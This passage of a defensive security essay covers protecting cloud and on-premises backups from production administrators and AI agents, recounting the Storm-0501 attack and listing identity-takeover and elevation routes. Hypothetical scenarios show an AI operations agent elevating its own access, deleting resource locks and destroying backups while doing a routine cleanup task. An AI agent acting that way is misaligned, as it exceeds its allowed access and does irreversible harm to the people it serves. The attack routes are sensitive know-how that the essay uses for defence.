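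Databarracks' *Why air-gapped recovery in the cloud needs genuine isolation* recommends avoiding this problem by keeping the recovery copy itself in a separate AWS organization, isolated from production. Databarracks sells recovery services, so it profits when customers buy a more elaborate setup, but the argument is sound. On AWS, a company could share its air-gapped vault with an account in the second organization, restore there and make a new backup of the result. It would have to repeat this on a schedule and pay for storage twice.

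The choice mostly depends on who has access to the management account. If it runs no workloads and no agent has credentials for it, one organization with a separate backup account stops an agent that administers production. If production runs in the management account, a separate member account adds little protection against such an agent, and the company needs to move production out or create the second organization. Companies that could not survive losing their data should probably do both, since the management account's administrators can also make mistakes or have their credentials stolen.

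### Inherited rights in Google Cloud and Azure

On AWS, an administrator of one member account has no automatic rights in another. In Google Cloud and Azure, resources inherit permissions granted at higher levels, so one grant can cover both production and backups.

Google Cloud arranges projects in folders under an organization. A role granted on a folder applies to every project inside it, and a project can't cancel a role granted above it. If an agent is made Owner of the folder that contains production, it also becomes Owner of any backup project in that folder. The backup project therefore belongs in a folder of its own, and nobody should give an agent a broad role at the organization level.

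In Google Cloud, an organization administrator can edit permissions at the top level, and so can grant itself any role on the backup project. Folder administrators can do the same within their folders. Google Cloud's deny policies, unlike AWS's service control policies, also apply to the most senior administrators, but an organization administrator can give itself the role that manages deny policies and then delete the policies.

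The owner of a Google Cloud project can shut it down with one request. Google Cloud deletes the project after 30 days, and the owner can restore it until then, although some services may delete their data sooner. A lien, a marker on the project, blocks the shutdown until someone removes it. Google Cloud adds a lien automatically when a customer locks a storage bucket's retention policy. The Owner role includes permission to remove liens, so a lien protects more reliably against accidental shutdowns than deliberate ones.

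Google Cloud's advice on recovery environments rules out sharing authentication, tooling, infrastructure or services with production, and allows access only through documented emergency procedures. A backup project in the same organization as production doesn't fully meet this standard, because the same administrators control both.

Azure groups subscriptions into management groups, which form a tree under a single root group for the whole tenant. An Owner of a management group is also Owner of every subscription beneath it. New subscriptions go directly under the root unless the customer changes that default, so a backup subscription inherits whatever access the company has granted at the root. The tenant's most senior Entra administrators can also give themselves rights at the root.

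Backups can also be harder to separate in Azure. Azure Backup has generally required a virtual machine's vault to be in the same subscription as the machine, so an Owner of the production subscription also has rights over the vault. The vault's immutability then has to provide most of the protection.

An Owner can usually cancel an Azure subscription too. Azure then disables the subscription and keeps its data for 30 to 90 days before deleting it. Resource locks normally block the deletion of whatever they cover, but they do not prevent a cancellation.

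### The seven powers from each position

The table applies to backups in a strictly locked vault, encrypted with the provider's own key, in an account, project or subscription separate from production but within the same organization. The last column covers an organization administrator in Google Cloud and an Owner of the root management group in Azure.

| Power | Administrator of the AWS production account | Administrator of the AWS backup account | Administrator of the AWS management account | Top-level administrator in Google Cloud or Azure |
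| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete a recovery point | No | Only after its retention ends | Only after its retention ends | Only after the enforced retention ends |
| Shorten retention | New copies only, down to the vault's minimum | Not for copies in the vault | New copies in every account, down to the vault's minimum | New copies only, down to any enforced minimum |
| Stop or redirect new backups | Yes | Yes, by refusing incoming copies | Yes, in every account | Yes |
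| Delete the vault | No | Only when empty | Only when empty | Only when empty |
| Destroy the encryption key | Production's key only, which stops new copies | No | Production's key only, which stops new copies | Production's key only, if the customer manages it |
| Close the owning account | No | Root user only, unless a policy denies it | Yes, with one request; AWS deletes the data after 90 days | Yes, though a lien must go first in Google Cloud |
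| Shut others out | Only in production | Yes, within the backup account | Yes, in every member account | Yes |

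## Shared identity providers as a route into backup accounts

A separate backup account keeps out an agent whose credentials work only in production. But at most companies, backup administrators sign in through the same identity provider as everyone else. An identity provider, such as Microsoft Entra ID or Okta, checks who users are and confirms their identity to other systems. Whoever administers it can therefore become a backup administrator without attacking the backup account.

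AWS's general advice leads customers to share one identity provider between production and backup accounts. Its standard design for backup and recovery has a central backup account, with backup roles assigned through IAM Identity Center. AWS's *SEC03-BP03 Establish emergency access process* recommends one centralized identity provider for the whole workforce. This is good advice for most accounts, because the company can enforce one sign-in policy and cut off a departing employee in one place. For backups, though, AWS recommends authentication separate from production's and notes that companies frequently overlook this.

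### What a federated sign-in proves

Suppose Dana administers backups at a company that keeps them in an AWS account and signs its staff in through Entra ID. When she opens the AWS console, AWS sends her browser to Entra. Entra checks her password and second factor and returns a signed statement that names her. AWS checks the signature against a certificate the company stored there when it set up the federation, then gives Dana a session with the role the company has assigned to her or her group.

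The signature proves to AWS that the company's Entra tenant issued the statement, but not that Dana herself signed in. If a help-desk tool reset her password at 14:02 and somebody else signed in as her at 14:05, AWS would receive the same kind of statement and record a normal sign-in by Dana. A review of the backup account would find nothing wrong, because nobody changed its permissions.

Many companies also synchronize Active Directory, the Microsoft directory behind most office Windows networks, to Entra ID. A program copies users, groups and usually a form of the users' passwords, so an Active Directory administrator can affect who signs in through Entra.

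### Five ways to become a backup administrator

Entra divides directory administration into roles. A Global Administrator can do everything in the directory, and the narrower roles cover parts of it.

The most ordinary route is a password reset. Microsoft lists six Entra roles, including Helpdesk Administrator, that can reset the password of a user who holds no directory role. Dana probably holds none, because her power comes from an AWS role. An Azure role wouldn't count as a directory role either. A help desk agent could therefore reset the password of the person who controls every backup. If the company puts Dana in a role-assignable group, which Entra protects more strictly, only a Global Administrator or a Privileged Authentication Administrator can reset her password.

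A new password isn't enough if Entra also asks for a second factor. But an Authentication Administrator can manage sign-in methods for some users, and a Privileged Authentication Administrator can manage them for all users, so either may be able to register a new factor for Dana. An account that has never had a second factor is easier to take over, because Entra may ask whoever has the password to register one.

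Companies usually assign the backup role to a group, so anyone who can edit the group can add another account, including one that an agent uses, without changing Dana's. If the group comes from Active Directory, administrators there can do the same. Microsoft (2026) warns that such a group can accidentally grant access in more than one tenant.

A Global Administrator can also edit role assignments in Azure, even without any Azure role to begin with.

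The last route is to add a trusted sign-in domain. A tenant can hand over sign-in for a domain to an outside identity provider, and it then accepts statements signed with that provider's certificate. A Global Administrator who registers their own provider can sign in as almost any user. Changing everyone's password afterward doesn't close this route, because these sign-ins don't use the tenant's passwords. Microsoft recommends a setting that makes Entra do its own second-factor check for such domains and ignore any such check reported by the outside provider.

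None of these routes defeats a strict vault lock, but each gives the agent every power that the lock leaves to a backup administrator.

### From the directory to every Azure subscription

Entra roles and Azure roles are separate, so a Global Administrator may start with no access to the backup subscription. Microsoft's *Elevate access to manage all Azure subscriptions and management groups* describes how they can use a switch in Entra's settings, or a single API request, to become User Access Administrator for every subscription and management group in the tenant. That role lets them see all resources and assign roles, so with one more request they can become Owner of a subscription and delete what is in it.

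The override has legitimate uses, like recovering a subscription after its only Owner leaves the organization. Microsoft also mentions using it to give an automated program, such as an invoicing tool, access to all subscriptions.

Many companies use Privileged Identity Management, a Microsoft service that grants an administrator role for a limited time, often after somebody approves. When the Global Administrator role ends, the elevated access it allowed remains. ADSecurity's *Entra & Azure Elevated Access Revisited*, an independent security blog post, likewise warns that removing someone from the role does not remove access they have already elevated. A company that takes away an agent's directory role after an incident therefore has to remove the elevated access separately.

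Elevation has also been hard to detect. ADSecurity argued in 2020 that nobody would know when a Global Administrator elevated their access. Microsoft has since added a list of users with elevated access and an audit log, which was in preview when ADSecurity described it. According to Microsoft's instructions, the entries appear in a separate directory log rather than the standard activity logs, so an alarm that watches only a subscription's log would miss the event.

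### The Storm-0501 attack

Storm-0501 is Microsoft's name for an extortion group that attacked US school districts in 2021 and later hospitals and other healthcare organizations. The group used to encrypt victims' computers with malware, but in an attack Microsoft described in August 2025, it destroyed cloud data with ordinary Azure requests.

The victim was a large company with several subsidiaries, each with its own Active Directory domain. The domains trusted one another, and the Entra Connect Sync program copied their users into several Entra tenants. Microsoft's description begins after the attackers had gained administrator rights in one domain. They took over a synchronization server and used its account to list the users, roles and Azure resources in one tenant. Then they tried to sign in there as several privileged users. They seem to have had valid passwords, but every attempt failed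 because the tenant required a second factor and applied Conditional Access, Entra's rules on the circumstances in which a user may sign in.

The attackers moved through the trusted domains to a second synchronization server, which fed a different tenant. There they found a non-human Global Administrator account that was synchronized from Active Directory and had no second factor. They reset its password in Active Directory, and the synchronization server copied the new password to Entra. When they signed in, Entra prompted them to register a second factor, and they registered their own.

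One rule still blocked the attackers, who could sign in to the Azure portal with this account only from a machine joined to both Active Directory and Entra. They tried several company machines before finding a server that qualified.

Once inside, the attackers registered their own Entra tenant as a trusted sign-in domain so they could return as almost any user. They elevated their access and gave themselves the Owner role on every Azure subscription they could reach. They mapped the company's data and its protections, opened storage accounts to the internet, and copied the contents out with AzCopy, Microsoft's transfer tool.

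The attackers then deleted disk snapshots, restore points for virtual machines, and backup containers (the groups a Recovery Services vault uses to organize the machines it backs up). Their main target was storage accounts. Some deletions failed because of resource locks or immutability policies, which keep stored files from being changed or deleted. The attackers removed several of these locks and policies and continued deleting.

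Some immutability policies held, presumably because they were locked, though Microsoft doesn't explain why. So the attackers created a new encryption key, encrypted the remaining storage with it and deleted the key. Azure keeps deleted keys recoverable for 90 days by default, so the company could still recover it. The attackers then demanded a ransom over Microsoft Teams, using an employee's compromised account.

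Microsoft takes the key recovery as proof that Azure prevents this kind of encryption for ransom. That seems too confident, because Microsoft also recommends that customers turn on purge protection, which stops a deleted key from being destroyed early. Without it, attackers with these rights could probably have destroyed the key. Microsoft doesn't report how much data the victim recovered or whether it paid.

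The case partly supports stricter sign-in policy, since the first tenant's rules worked. But one exception, a service account without a second factor, was enough for the attack to succeed. The company's separate tenants didn't contain the damage because the domains beneath them were connected. Microsoft advises keeping Global Administrator accounts out of Active Directory entirely and registering their second factors before anyone else can. It has also reduced the permissions of the synchronization account.

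### What an agent could do with the same rights

An AI agent with a Global Administrator's credentials starts with the access that Storm-0501 gained only after much effort. The table compares the attackers' steps with what such an agent could do.

| Storm-0501's step | Agent with Global Administrator rights |
| --- | --- |
| Take over Active Directory and a synchronization server | Not needed |
| Reset a privileged account's password and register a second factor | Not needed, since its own credentials work |
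| Sign in from an approved machine | Already done if it runs in an administrator's session |
| Register a trusted sign-in domain | Possible with freely available tools |
| Elevate access to all subscriptions | One request |
| Become Owner of each subscription | One request per subscription |
| Delete snapshots, storage accounts and backup containers | Possible where no lock applies |
| Remove resource locks and unlocked immutability policies | Possible |
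| Encrypt the rest and delete the key | Possible, though the key is recoverable for 90 days by default |

An agent with an ordinary task is unlikely to register a sign-in domain or encrypt storage, but it could easily elevate its access. Suppose an administrator asks it to find and delete unused disks across the company, and it can see only three of the twelve subscriptions. Microsoft's documentation gives elevation as the remedy for a Global Administrator who can't see a subscription, so the agent elevates its access, then makes itself Owner to delete the disks. In the backup subscription it finds hundreds of snapshots that no running machine uses. A resource lock blocks the first deletion, so the agent deletes the lock. The log then shows the same sequence of requests as in the Storm-0501 attack, even though the user and the task are legitimate.

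An agent can also lock administrators out of the backups without touching Azure. Companies regularly disable directory accounts that seem unused, and an agent doing this could disable backup administrators' special accounts, which may rarely be used. *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), points out that an attacker who deletes or disables a company's identities doesn't need to delete its data. It recommends a way into the backups that works even when all the company's own systems are down, such as a separate account and device, or a passphrase that the company keeps on paper and gives to the provider by phone.

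### Four designs for backup sign-in

#### The same provider with a stricter policy

Microsoft generally recommends a single tenant if it meets a company's needs. Within that tenant, the company can apply stricter rules to backup administrators, giving them no permanent rights, requiring them to request the role when they need it, and letting them sign in only from locked-down workstations. Microsoft also advises having fewer than five Global Administrators. These measures would keep a help-desk agent, and most thieves with a password, out of the backup accounts.

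Policies in a shared tenant don't stop a Global Administrator, who can change them. Microsoft says a Global Administrator always has access to everything in the tenant, and it therefore departs from its general advice for backups. If production's Authentication Administrators must not be able to affect a resource, Microsoft tells customers to put it in a separate tenant with its own Authentication Administrators, and it lists backups as a use for this method.

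#### Hardware keys

A hardware security key is a small device that signs a challenge from the genuine sign-in page. A fake page can't use its response, and a password reset doesn't produce a copy of the key. If the service account in the Storm-0501 attack had required one, the attackers' new password would have been useless. (A person would have had to press the key, so the company would have needed a different arrangement for whatever program used the account.)

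Keys don't protect against a directory administrator who can register another sign-in method for the user or exempt the account from the rule requiring a key. An agent running in Dana's open session doesn't need her key either.

Accounts are often most vulnerable when people register sign-in methods. Microsoft's *Best practices for all isolation architectures* suggests allowing registration only under controlled conditions, such as from a workstation in an office that people must visit in person. An agent can't easily meet that condition unless it has permission to change the policy.

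#### A separate tenant

A second tenant has its own directory roles, so a Global Administrator in the production tenant holds none of them. ADSecurity's post also recommends a separate tenant for sensitive systems. But the isolation depends largely on which tenant's accounts the administrators use there.

Companies often invite employees into the backup tenant as guests so that they can keep their usual passwords. According to Microsoft (2026), administrators of a user's home tenant manage the credentials, sign-in methods and device requirements, while the other tenant's administrators manage only the access. An agent that takes over an employee's production account can therefore enter the backup tenant as that employee. For this reason, Microsoft's *Resource isolation with multiple tenants* distinguishes isolating resources from isolating identities. Guest accounts isolate only resources,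 as does Azure Lighthouse, a service for managing another tenant's Azure resources.

If the backup tenant trusts production's second-factor check for guest accounts, it still depends on production's administrators. If it doesn't, guests have to register a new factor in the backup tenant, and only one factor protects their first sign-in.

Full isolation means accounts that exist only in the backup tenant, with guest access turned off. Microsoft (2026) also suggests separate devices for the people who use these accounts. The accounts must not come from the production Active Directory, or the two tenants will share the weakness that Storm-0501 exploited. Microsoft's Tenant Governance gives administrators of one tenant access to others without local accounts in each. Microsoft says that Tenant Governance can set up this access automatically when someone creates a tenant, so a company should check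 that its backup tenant isn't included.

On Azure, a separate tenant can't cover every backup, because a virtual machine's vault generally has to stay in the machine's own subscription. Microsoft's examples of separate backup administration use its approval feature, which leaves the vault where it is. The separate tenant is better suited to copies that can be moved.

On AWS, a second organization with its own Identity Center adds little isolation if that Identity Center accepts sign-ins from production's Entra tenant. AWS recommends an independent identity provider for the second organization. AWS's emergency sign-in may not help either, because it covers an outage of Identity Center but, in the standard setup, still requires the company's external identity provider to be available.

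#### Local accounts on the backup console

A backup product can keep its own list of users. *IT Backup* (2025), from the French national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, requires an independent authentication system for backup servers, which can be local accounts or a directory used only for administration. It also prohibits joining the servers to the production Windows domain. Each administrator should have a personal account used only for backups.

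If the backup console uses local accounts, production's directory administrators can't reset the passwords, but they can still get in indirectly. If Dana keeps the console's password in a vault that she opens with her production sign-in, an agent that takes over that sign-in can read the password. If she reaches the console through a shared server that production administrators run, they may be able to take over her session. Microsoft advises protecting any such intermediary as strictly as the system it leads to.

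#### Comparing the designs

| Design | What it stops | What a Global Administrator in production can still do | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same provider, stricter policy | Stolen passwords and help-desk resets | Change the policy and sign in as a backup administrator | Some delay when staff need access |
| Same provider, hardware keys | Phishing and password resets | Register another sign-in method or exempt an account | Spare keys and a safe way to replace lost ones |
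| Separate tenant, guest accounts | Elevation from the production tenant | Take over a guest's home account | A second set of policies |
| Separate tenant, its own accounts | All five routes | Nothing directly | Separate accounts, devices, licenses and logs |
| Local accounts on the console | All five routes | Nothing directly, but perhaps read a stored password | Removing leavers by hand |

A company can combine a shared identity provider with separate backup accounts. ANSSI recommends at least two backup roles, one for daily tasks and one for strategy and configuration. The daily role could use the shared provider with hardware keys, as long as it can only run and check backups. The role that deletes copies, changes retention or manages keys needs the most protection and could use separate accounts. Few people need this role, and only rarely, so the inconvenience is small.

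### What separation costs

Separate backup accounts can stay active after their owners leave the company. If Dana resigns, the personnel department disables her production account, and she immediately loses access to everything that depends on it. Her account in the backup tenant keeps working until somebody disables it too. If the company reviews those accounts every quarter, she could have access to its backups for up to three months. If she can sign in only with a hardware key, collecting the key on her last day prevents most of this leftover access.

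Accounts with no obvious owner, such as a consultant's test account or a login for an old reporting script, can sit in a rarely used tenant for years. Microsoft cites the overhead and risk of separate local administrator accounts in its case for Tenant Governance. This is a fair point, but a company that adopts Tenant Governance for its backup tenant gives up that tenant's isolation from production identities.

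Automation can remove departing staff's accounts faster, but it needs rights in the backup tenant. In an example from Microsoft, a program deletes an engineer's account in the isolated tenant when the engineer changes jobs. If that program acts on production's personnel records, anyone who can edit the records can affect the backup tenant. A program that can create accounts there would let an agent add one for itself. A program that can only disable accounts is safer, but an agent that misread a staff list could use it to lock out every backup administrator. For a team of five, it seems better for the program to notify a person, who then makes the change. The company can also have all accounts except emergency ones expire every 90 days unless somebody renews them.

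A separate backup tenant is also harder to monitor, because its audit logs stay inside it and the team watching production can't see them unless the company forwards them. The Storm-0501 victim had a similar gap in monitoring. Only one of its tenants had Microsoft's endpoint protection. The attackers checked machines for it before acting, and the first synchronization server they took over didn't have it. ANSSI recommends sending backup logs to a central collector. If the backup side sends them, production needs no credentials for the backup tenant. NCSC adds that alerts about changes to administrator accounts should reach people even when the company's own systems are compromised, so production's email can't be the only channel.

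Keeping production and backup in separate tenants also lets their policies become inconsistent. A company that tightens its sign-in rules after an incident has to change them in both tenants, and it is likely to forget the one that few people use. Someone with both tenants open can also make a change in the wrong one, so Microsoft suggests giving isolated tenants clearly different branding. That may help a person, but it does little for an agent that sends its requests through the API, so the company shouldn't give the same agent credentials for both tenants.

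## Backup servers joined to the production Windows domain

Shared sign-in is an older problem for companies that back up their own data centers. Their backup software often runs on a Windows server in the same Active Directory domain as everything else. A domain is a set of computers and users that share one directory, which runs on servers called domain controllers. Veeam, a large seller of backup software, advises against joining the backup server to the production domain, and ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, prohibits it. Many companies join it anyway so that staff can manage it like any other machine.

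### What domain membership gives away

When a server joins a domain, Windows adds the Domain Admins group to the server's own list of administrators. Members of that group can then read or delete any file on the server and stop any program.

The server's owner can remove Domain Admins from the local Administrators group, but domain administrators can add it back through Group Policy, which distributes settings and scripts to the computers in a domain. Each computer fetches its policies from a domain controller roughly every 90 minutes and applies them with full rights, so a domain administrator can run a script on the backup server without signing in to it. A firewall around the backup network doesn't help much, because the server makes the connection itself and needs it to function as a domain member.

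The server also relies on domain controllers to verify sign-ins, so a domain administrator can reset Dana's password and open the backup console as her. Veeam's *Why not in Production domain?*, a guide that the company's solutions architects wrote and its developers haven't verified, warns that a domain controller failure can interfere with restores, because the console needs the controllers for sign-in and for finding other servers by name. An agent that breaks the domain controllers can therefore hold up restores without touching a backup.

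### From the backup server to the copies

Suppose a company backs up 200 virtual machines every night. A backup server runs the jobs and keeps the catalog, a database that lists the backups and where they are stored. The backups go to a repository, a second Windows server with large disks. Both servers are in the production domain.

Veeam's software normally treats the server's administrators as backup administrators, so a domain administrator can open the console and delete backups, shorten retention or switch off jobs. In a forum thread called *v13 B&R Server on Domain*, a product management analyst at Veeam suggests reducing the risk with a second factor for the console. This makes the console harder to misuse, but a domain administrator can still delete the backups with one command outside the console, because they are ordinary files on the repository's disks.

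Deleting only the catalog does less harm. Staff can usually rebuild it from the backup files, provided they have the encryption passwords.

According to Veeam's *Securing Backup Infrastructure*, the catalog server's database also holds the credentials for the systems it connects to, including production systems, and anyone with administrator rights on that server can decrypt them. If the company had kept the repository out of the domain but saved its password on the backup server, a domain administrator could still get into the repository. The same guidance warns about mount servers, the machines that open a backup so that staff can restore single files, because they have access to both the repositories and the hosts that run the virtual machines.

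### Flaws open to any domain user

All of this requires domain administrator rights. But since March 2025, Veeam has fixed a series of flaws that let ordinary domain users attack the backup system. Most allowed remote code execution, meaning the attacker could run their own programs on the server over the network. Severity scores use CVSS, an industry scale that goes up to 10.

| Fixed in | Who could exploit it | Severity | Affected |
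| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | Any domain user | 9.9 | Domain-joined servers, version 12 |
| June 2025 | Any domain user | 9.9 | Domain-joined servers |
| October 2025 | Any domain user (two flaws) | 9.9 each | Domain-joined servers, version 12 |
| March 2026 | Any domain user (three flaws) | 9.9, 9.9 and 8.8 | Version 12 |
| March 2026 | Any domain user | 9.9 | Version 13 on Windows |
| June 2026 | Any domain user | 9.4, on a newer edition of the scale | Domain-joined servers, version 12 |

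Veeam's *CVE-2025-23120* (2025) describes the first flaw. A salesperson's account was enough to exploit it, including one compromised through a phishing email. Security company Rapid7 (2025) noted that Veeam calls domain-joined backup servers bad practice, but Rapid7 believed they were relatively common. SC Media's *Veeam releases security update for critical backup server vulnerability* made the same point about the June 2026 flaw.

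*Critical Vulnerability in Veeam Backup & Replication* (2025), from CERT-EU, the EU institutions' computer security team, describes the June 2025 flaw as a likely way around the first fix. When Veeam (2025) fixed two more flaws in October, it said the design of its new version 13 ruled out flaws of this type. Five months later, Veeam (2026) fixed a flaw rated 9.9 for severity in version 13 on Windows that domain users could also exploit. Veeam may regard it as a different type, but a customer who had relied on the October note and kept a version 13 server in the domain was still exposed. According to Veeam (2026), the June 2026 flaw doesn't affect version 13.

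The 8.8 flaw in version 12 deserves more attention than its score alone would warrant. According to Veeam (2026), it let a domain user alter files in a repository, so an attacker could have damaged the backup copies directly.

Each of these advisories warns that attackers study fixes to learn how to attack unpatched servers. A company that keeps its backup server in the domain should therefore install Veeam's fixes within days.

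Taking the server out of the domain removes the largest group of possible attackers, but the server still needs patches. *「Veeam Backup & Replication 12」に深刻な脆弱性* (Security NEXT, 2026), an October report from a Japanese security news site, described a flaw rated 9.4 for severity and open to anyone with the Backup Viewer role, which can view backups but not change them. A monitoring agent that reports on last night's jobs would hold this role. The March fixes for version 13 closed a similar flaw.

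### How often attackers reach backups

The best-known figures come from Sophos' *The Impact Of Compromised Backups On Ransomware Outcomes* (2024). Sophos, which sells security products, paid for the survey, and the research agency Vanson Bourne carried it out in early 2024. Sophos reports that the respondents were 2,974 IT and security professionals whose organizations had been hit by ransomware in the previous year. They came from 14 countries, according to TechNewsWorld's *Ransomware Gangs Targeting Backups To Maximize Payoffs*.

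Of these victims, 94% said that the attackers had tried to compromise their backups, and 57% of the attempts succeeded, so about 54% of the victims had their backups compromised. Attempt rates were similar across sectors, with the lowest at 82% in distribution and transport. Success rates varied more. TechRadar's *Ransomware attackers are increasingly targeting backups* gives 79% for energy, oil and gas, and utilities, and 71% for education.

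These numbers are good evidence that attackers routinely look for backups, but weaker evidence of how often backups fail. Sophos describes the first result as attacks in which "attackers attempted to compromise backups", which could mean anything from a failed sign-in to mass deletion. The respondents judged this for themselves, and all of them had already suffered an attack. The published figures also don't separate companies with domain-joined backup servers from the rest, so they can't show how much removing a backup server from the domain helps.

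Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) has newer data on recovery, from a survey, also commissioned by Sophos, of 2,158 victims in 17 countries between January and March 2026. Of the 1,214 whose data the attackers had encrypted, 66% had used backups to get data back and 48% had paid, with multiple answers allowed. Sophos credits renewed investment in backups for the rise in their use from 54% the year before, but the share was between 68% and 73% in its surveys of 2022 to 2024, so most of the rise is a return to the earlier level. The other third did not necessarily lose their backups to an attacker, since some may have had no usable ones.

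Half of the attacks in the 2026 survey began with a phishing or other malicious email. These emails typically give the attacker an ordinary employee's account, which was enough to exploit the Veeam flaws.

### Routes that survive leaving the domain

After a company removes its backup server from the domain, production administrators may still be able to destroy the backups through four other systems, which staff commonly manage with domain accounts.

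A hypervisor, such as VMware's ESXi, is software that runs virtual machines on a physical host. If the backup server or the repository is a virtual machine, a hypervisor administrator can delete it and its disks, or attach a copy of its disk to another machine and read the stored passwords. Running the repository on its own physical server removes it from the hypervisor administrator's control.

A storage array is a cabinet of disks that many servers share. If the repository keeps its files on one, an array administrator can delete the whole volume, and no repository setting can prevent it. Veeam advises accepting connections to storage devices only from authorized users on trusted machines.

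Most physical servers also contain a small management computer that works even when the server is off. Anyone who can sign in to it can start the server from a different disk image and wipe the drives. IT departments install remote-management software that runs commands with full rights on every machine, and removing a server from the domain doesn't uninstall it. Veeam's *General Security Considerations* recommends switching off Remote Desktop and three other Windows remote services on backup machines that don't need them.

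A shared password manager that accepts domain sign-ins can reopen all of these routes at once, so the backup team needs a separate one that doesn't use domain accounts. Backup passwords must also differ from production passwords, because a Windows server outside the domain may accept a domain account's sign-in if it has a local account with the same name and password.

### Four designs and their upkeep

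The simplest design is a workgroup server, a Windows machine with only its own local accounts. Veeam recommends it for small and medium-sized companies. Nothing in production can reset the server's passwords or send it policies, and the design needs no extra servers. But staff have to configure each machine separately. With six backup machines and four administrators, a company has to maintain 24 local accounts and disable six of them when one administrator leaves. Sign-in also falls back on NTLM, an older and weaker protocol than Kerberos, which domains use.

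For larger companies, Veeam recommends a management domain that contains only the backup machines and their administrators. It has to be in its own forest, the unit that groups Active Directory domains, because domains in the same forest trust one another automatically. Disabling a departing administrator's account then takes one change, and Group Policy configures all six machines. But the company has to run, patch and back up domain controllers for a handful of users, and employ somebody who understands those controllers.

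The two forests can stay unconnected, or production can trust the management forest so that backup administrators can work on production machines. The trust should be one-way. Production administrators can't reverse it on their own, but they may still be able to take over a management account's session on a production server.

Both designs protect the backup server, while a hardened repository protects the copies even if an attacker controls that server. The repository is a Linux machine that marks each backup file as immutable for a set number of days. The backup server can send new files and read old ones, but only root, the Linux administrator account, can remove the mark early. Staff enter the repository's administrator password once, during setup, and Veeam doesn't keep it, so an intruder who decrypts the passwords stored on the backup server won't find it. Staff then turn off SSH, the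 usual remote sign-in for Linux, and turn it back on at the machine's keyboard when they need it.

This also makes the repository more work to maintain. Patching the server or replacing a failed disk may mean a trip to the data center, and nobody can free up space by deleting files early, so the company has to buy enough disks in advance. If an agent switches off the backup jobs, the existing files still expire on schedule, as they do with a cloud vault lock.

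The last option is an appliance, a complete system that the vendor has already locked down. Veeam offers one based on Linux, so a company that uses it no longer has to secure a Windows server. The domain-user flaw that Veeam found in version 13 on Windows didn't affect the appliance, but the Backup Viewer flaw did, as did another that let low-privileged users extract saved credentials. Veeam is also still releasing fixes. CERT-FR's *Multiples vulnérabilités dans les produits Veeam* (2026), a French government notice dated October 28, lists new ones for version 13.

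| Design | What a production domain administrator loses | Regular upkeep | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workgroup server | Policy control, password resets | Local accounts and settings on each machine | Forgotten accounts, reused passwords |
| Management forest | Policy control, password resets | Domain controllers, and staff who know them | Management accounts used on production machines |
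| Hardened repository | Early deletion, even from the backup server | Visits for maintenance, spare disk space | Root access through the hypervisor or management computer |
| Vendor appliance | Windows administration of the server | Vendor's updates | Flaws in the product, sign-in through production's directory |

A company can combine these designs. One with two administrators and one backup server probably gets the most for its effort from a workgroup server and a hardened repository on physical hardware. A management forest becomes worthwhile when managing local accounts takes more time than running the extra domain controllers would. If a company can make only one change this year, the repository seems the best choice, because the other three designs leave the backup copies exposed to anyone who takes over the backup server.

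### An AI operations agent with a domain administrator's account

Programs that work across many Windows servers run under a service account, a domain account that belongs to no person. Companies often add these accounts to Domain Admins to avoid working out which permissions the program needs. An AI agent that installs updates and handles support tickets may run under one of these existing accounts.

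An agent running under a domain account that the backup server accepts can delete backups without exploiting a flaw or entering a password, because Windows presents the account's identity automatically whenever the agent sends a command to another machine in the domain. Suppose a ticket says that server BK01 has 2% of its disk space left. The agent connects, finds 40 terabytes of large files that no program has opened for weeks, and deletes the oldest half. Those files were backups, because BK01 is the backup repository. The agent never used the backup console, so the console's roles and second factor did not stop the deletion, and the catalog keeps listing the deleted backups until a job or a restore fails.

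A Group Policy change can disrupt backups without anyone connecting to the backup server. An agent that disables a risky Windows service across the domain may also disable one that the backup software depends on, stopping every job that night.

A service account can't easily use a second factor. Blocking the account from signing in to the backup servers prevents accidents like the one on BK01, but an agent with domain administrator rights can remove the block. Once the backup servers are outside the domain, the agent's commands fail there because its account has no rights on them.

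The company should also take the agent's account out of Domain Admins and give it rights only on the servers it maintains. Even then, the agent may find the password to an account with more rights. In August 2026, Veeam fixed a version 13 flaw that wrote passwords in plain text to log files on the machines being backed up (Veeam, 2026). Some companies use a domain administrator's account for these backups, and an agent looking into a failed backup would read those logs first. The fix doesn't remove the old log files, so Veeam advises customers to change the passwords.

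## Who starts the copy: push and pull backups

In a push backup, the production machine starts the copy and sends its data to the backup store, so it holds a credential for the store, and the backup server needs none for production. In a pull backup, the backup server starts the copy and reads the data from production, so it holds a credential for production.

| | Push | Pull |
| --- | --- | --- |
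| Who holds a credential | Each production machine, for the backup store | The backup system, for every production machine |
| An agent or intruder controls production | It can do whatever the store's credential allows | It has no way into the store, but it controls what the backup system reads |
| An agent or intruder controls the backup system | It has the copies, but no way into production | It has the copies and a way into production |

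BorgBackup, a free backup program, normally pushes, though its users have argued about whether it should. Lord (2019), in *borgbackup 1.2.0a5 alpha release*, a message to the program's mailing list, called pull "by far, the strongest security model", because a firewall can then stop production machines from contacting the backup server at all. A reply in the same thread defended push because the production machine can encrypt its data before sending it, so the company doesn't have to trust the backup server, which may belong to somebody else. Lord's argument carries more weight here because it addresses the risk from production, where an agent may have administrator rights, while the reply addresses the risk from the backup server. However, a push store that refuses deletions removes much of the difference between the two methods.

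### Push with permission only to add

Suppose a database server writes a file to a cloud storage bucket every night. If its credential has full rights over the bucket, an agent on the server can delete every file there. The company can instead give the server permission only to create files.

Permission to create a file can also allow replacing one. On Google Cloud, replacing a file takes both the create and delete permissions, so a server with only the create permission can't overwrite last night's backup. On AWS, the ordinary write permission is enough to save an empty file under an existing backup's name. According to AWS's *How to prevent object overwrites with conditional writes*, a request can include an `If-None-Match` header, which makes it fail if the name is already in use. An agent writing its own requests may omit the header, but AWS's *Enforce conditional writes on Amazon S3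 buckets* describes a bucket policy that requires all senders to include it.

A lock on the stored files protects them from everyone else who can delete, including the bucket's administrators if the lock is strict. On AWS, if someone overwrites a locked file with an empty one, the original survives as an older version. A restore script that fetches the newest version would get the empty file, so staff need to know they may have to request an earlier one.

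Locks work less well with backup programs that store each piece of data once and let later backups refer to it. If the company locks each file for 30 days, a piece uploaded 60 days ago is no longer locked, even though last night's backup needs it. Someone with delete rights could remove that piece and ruin the new backup. The company needs software that renews the lock on pieces still in use, or it must make regular full backups.

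### Append-only repositories

BorgBackup and restic, another free program, both store backups this way, in a folder of files called a repository. Both have an append-only mode for repositories that receive backups from machines the company doesn't fully trust, but the two modes work differently.

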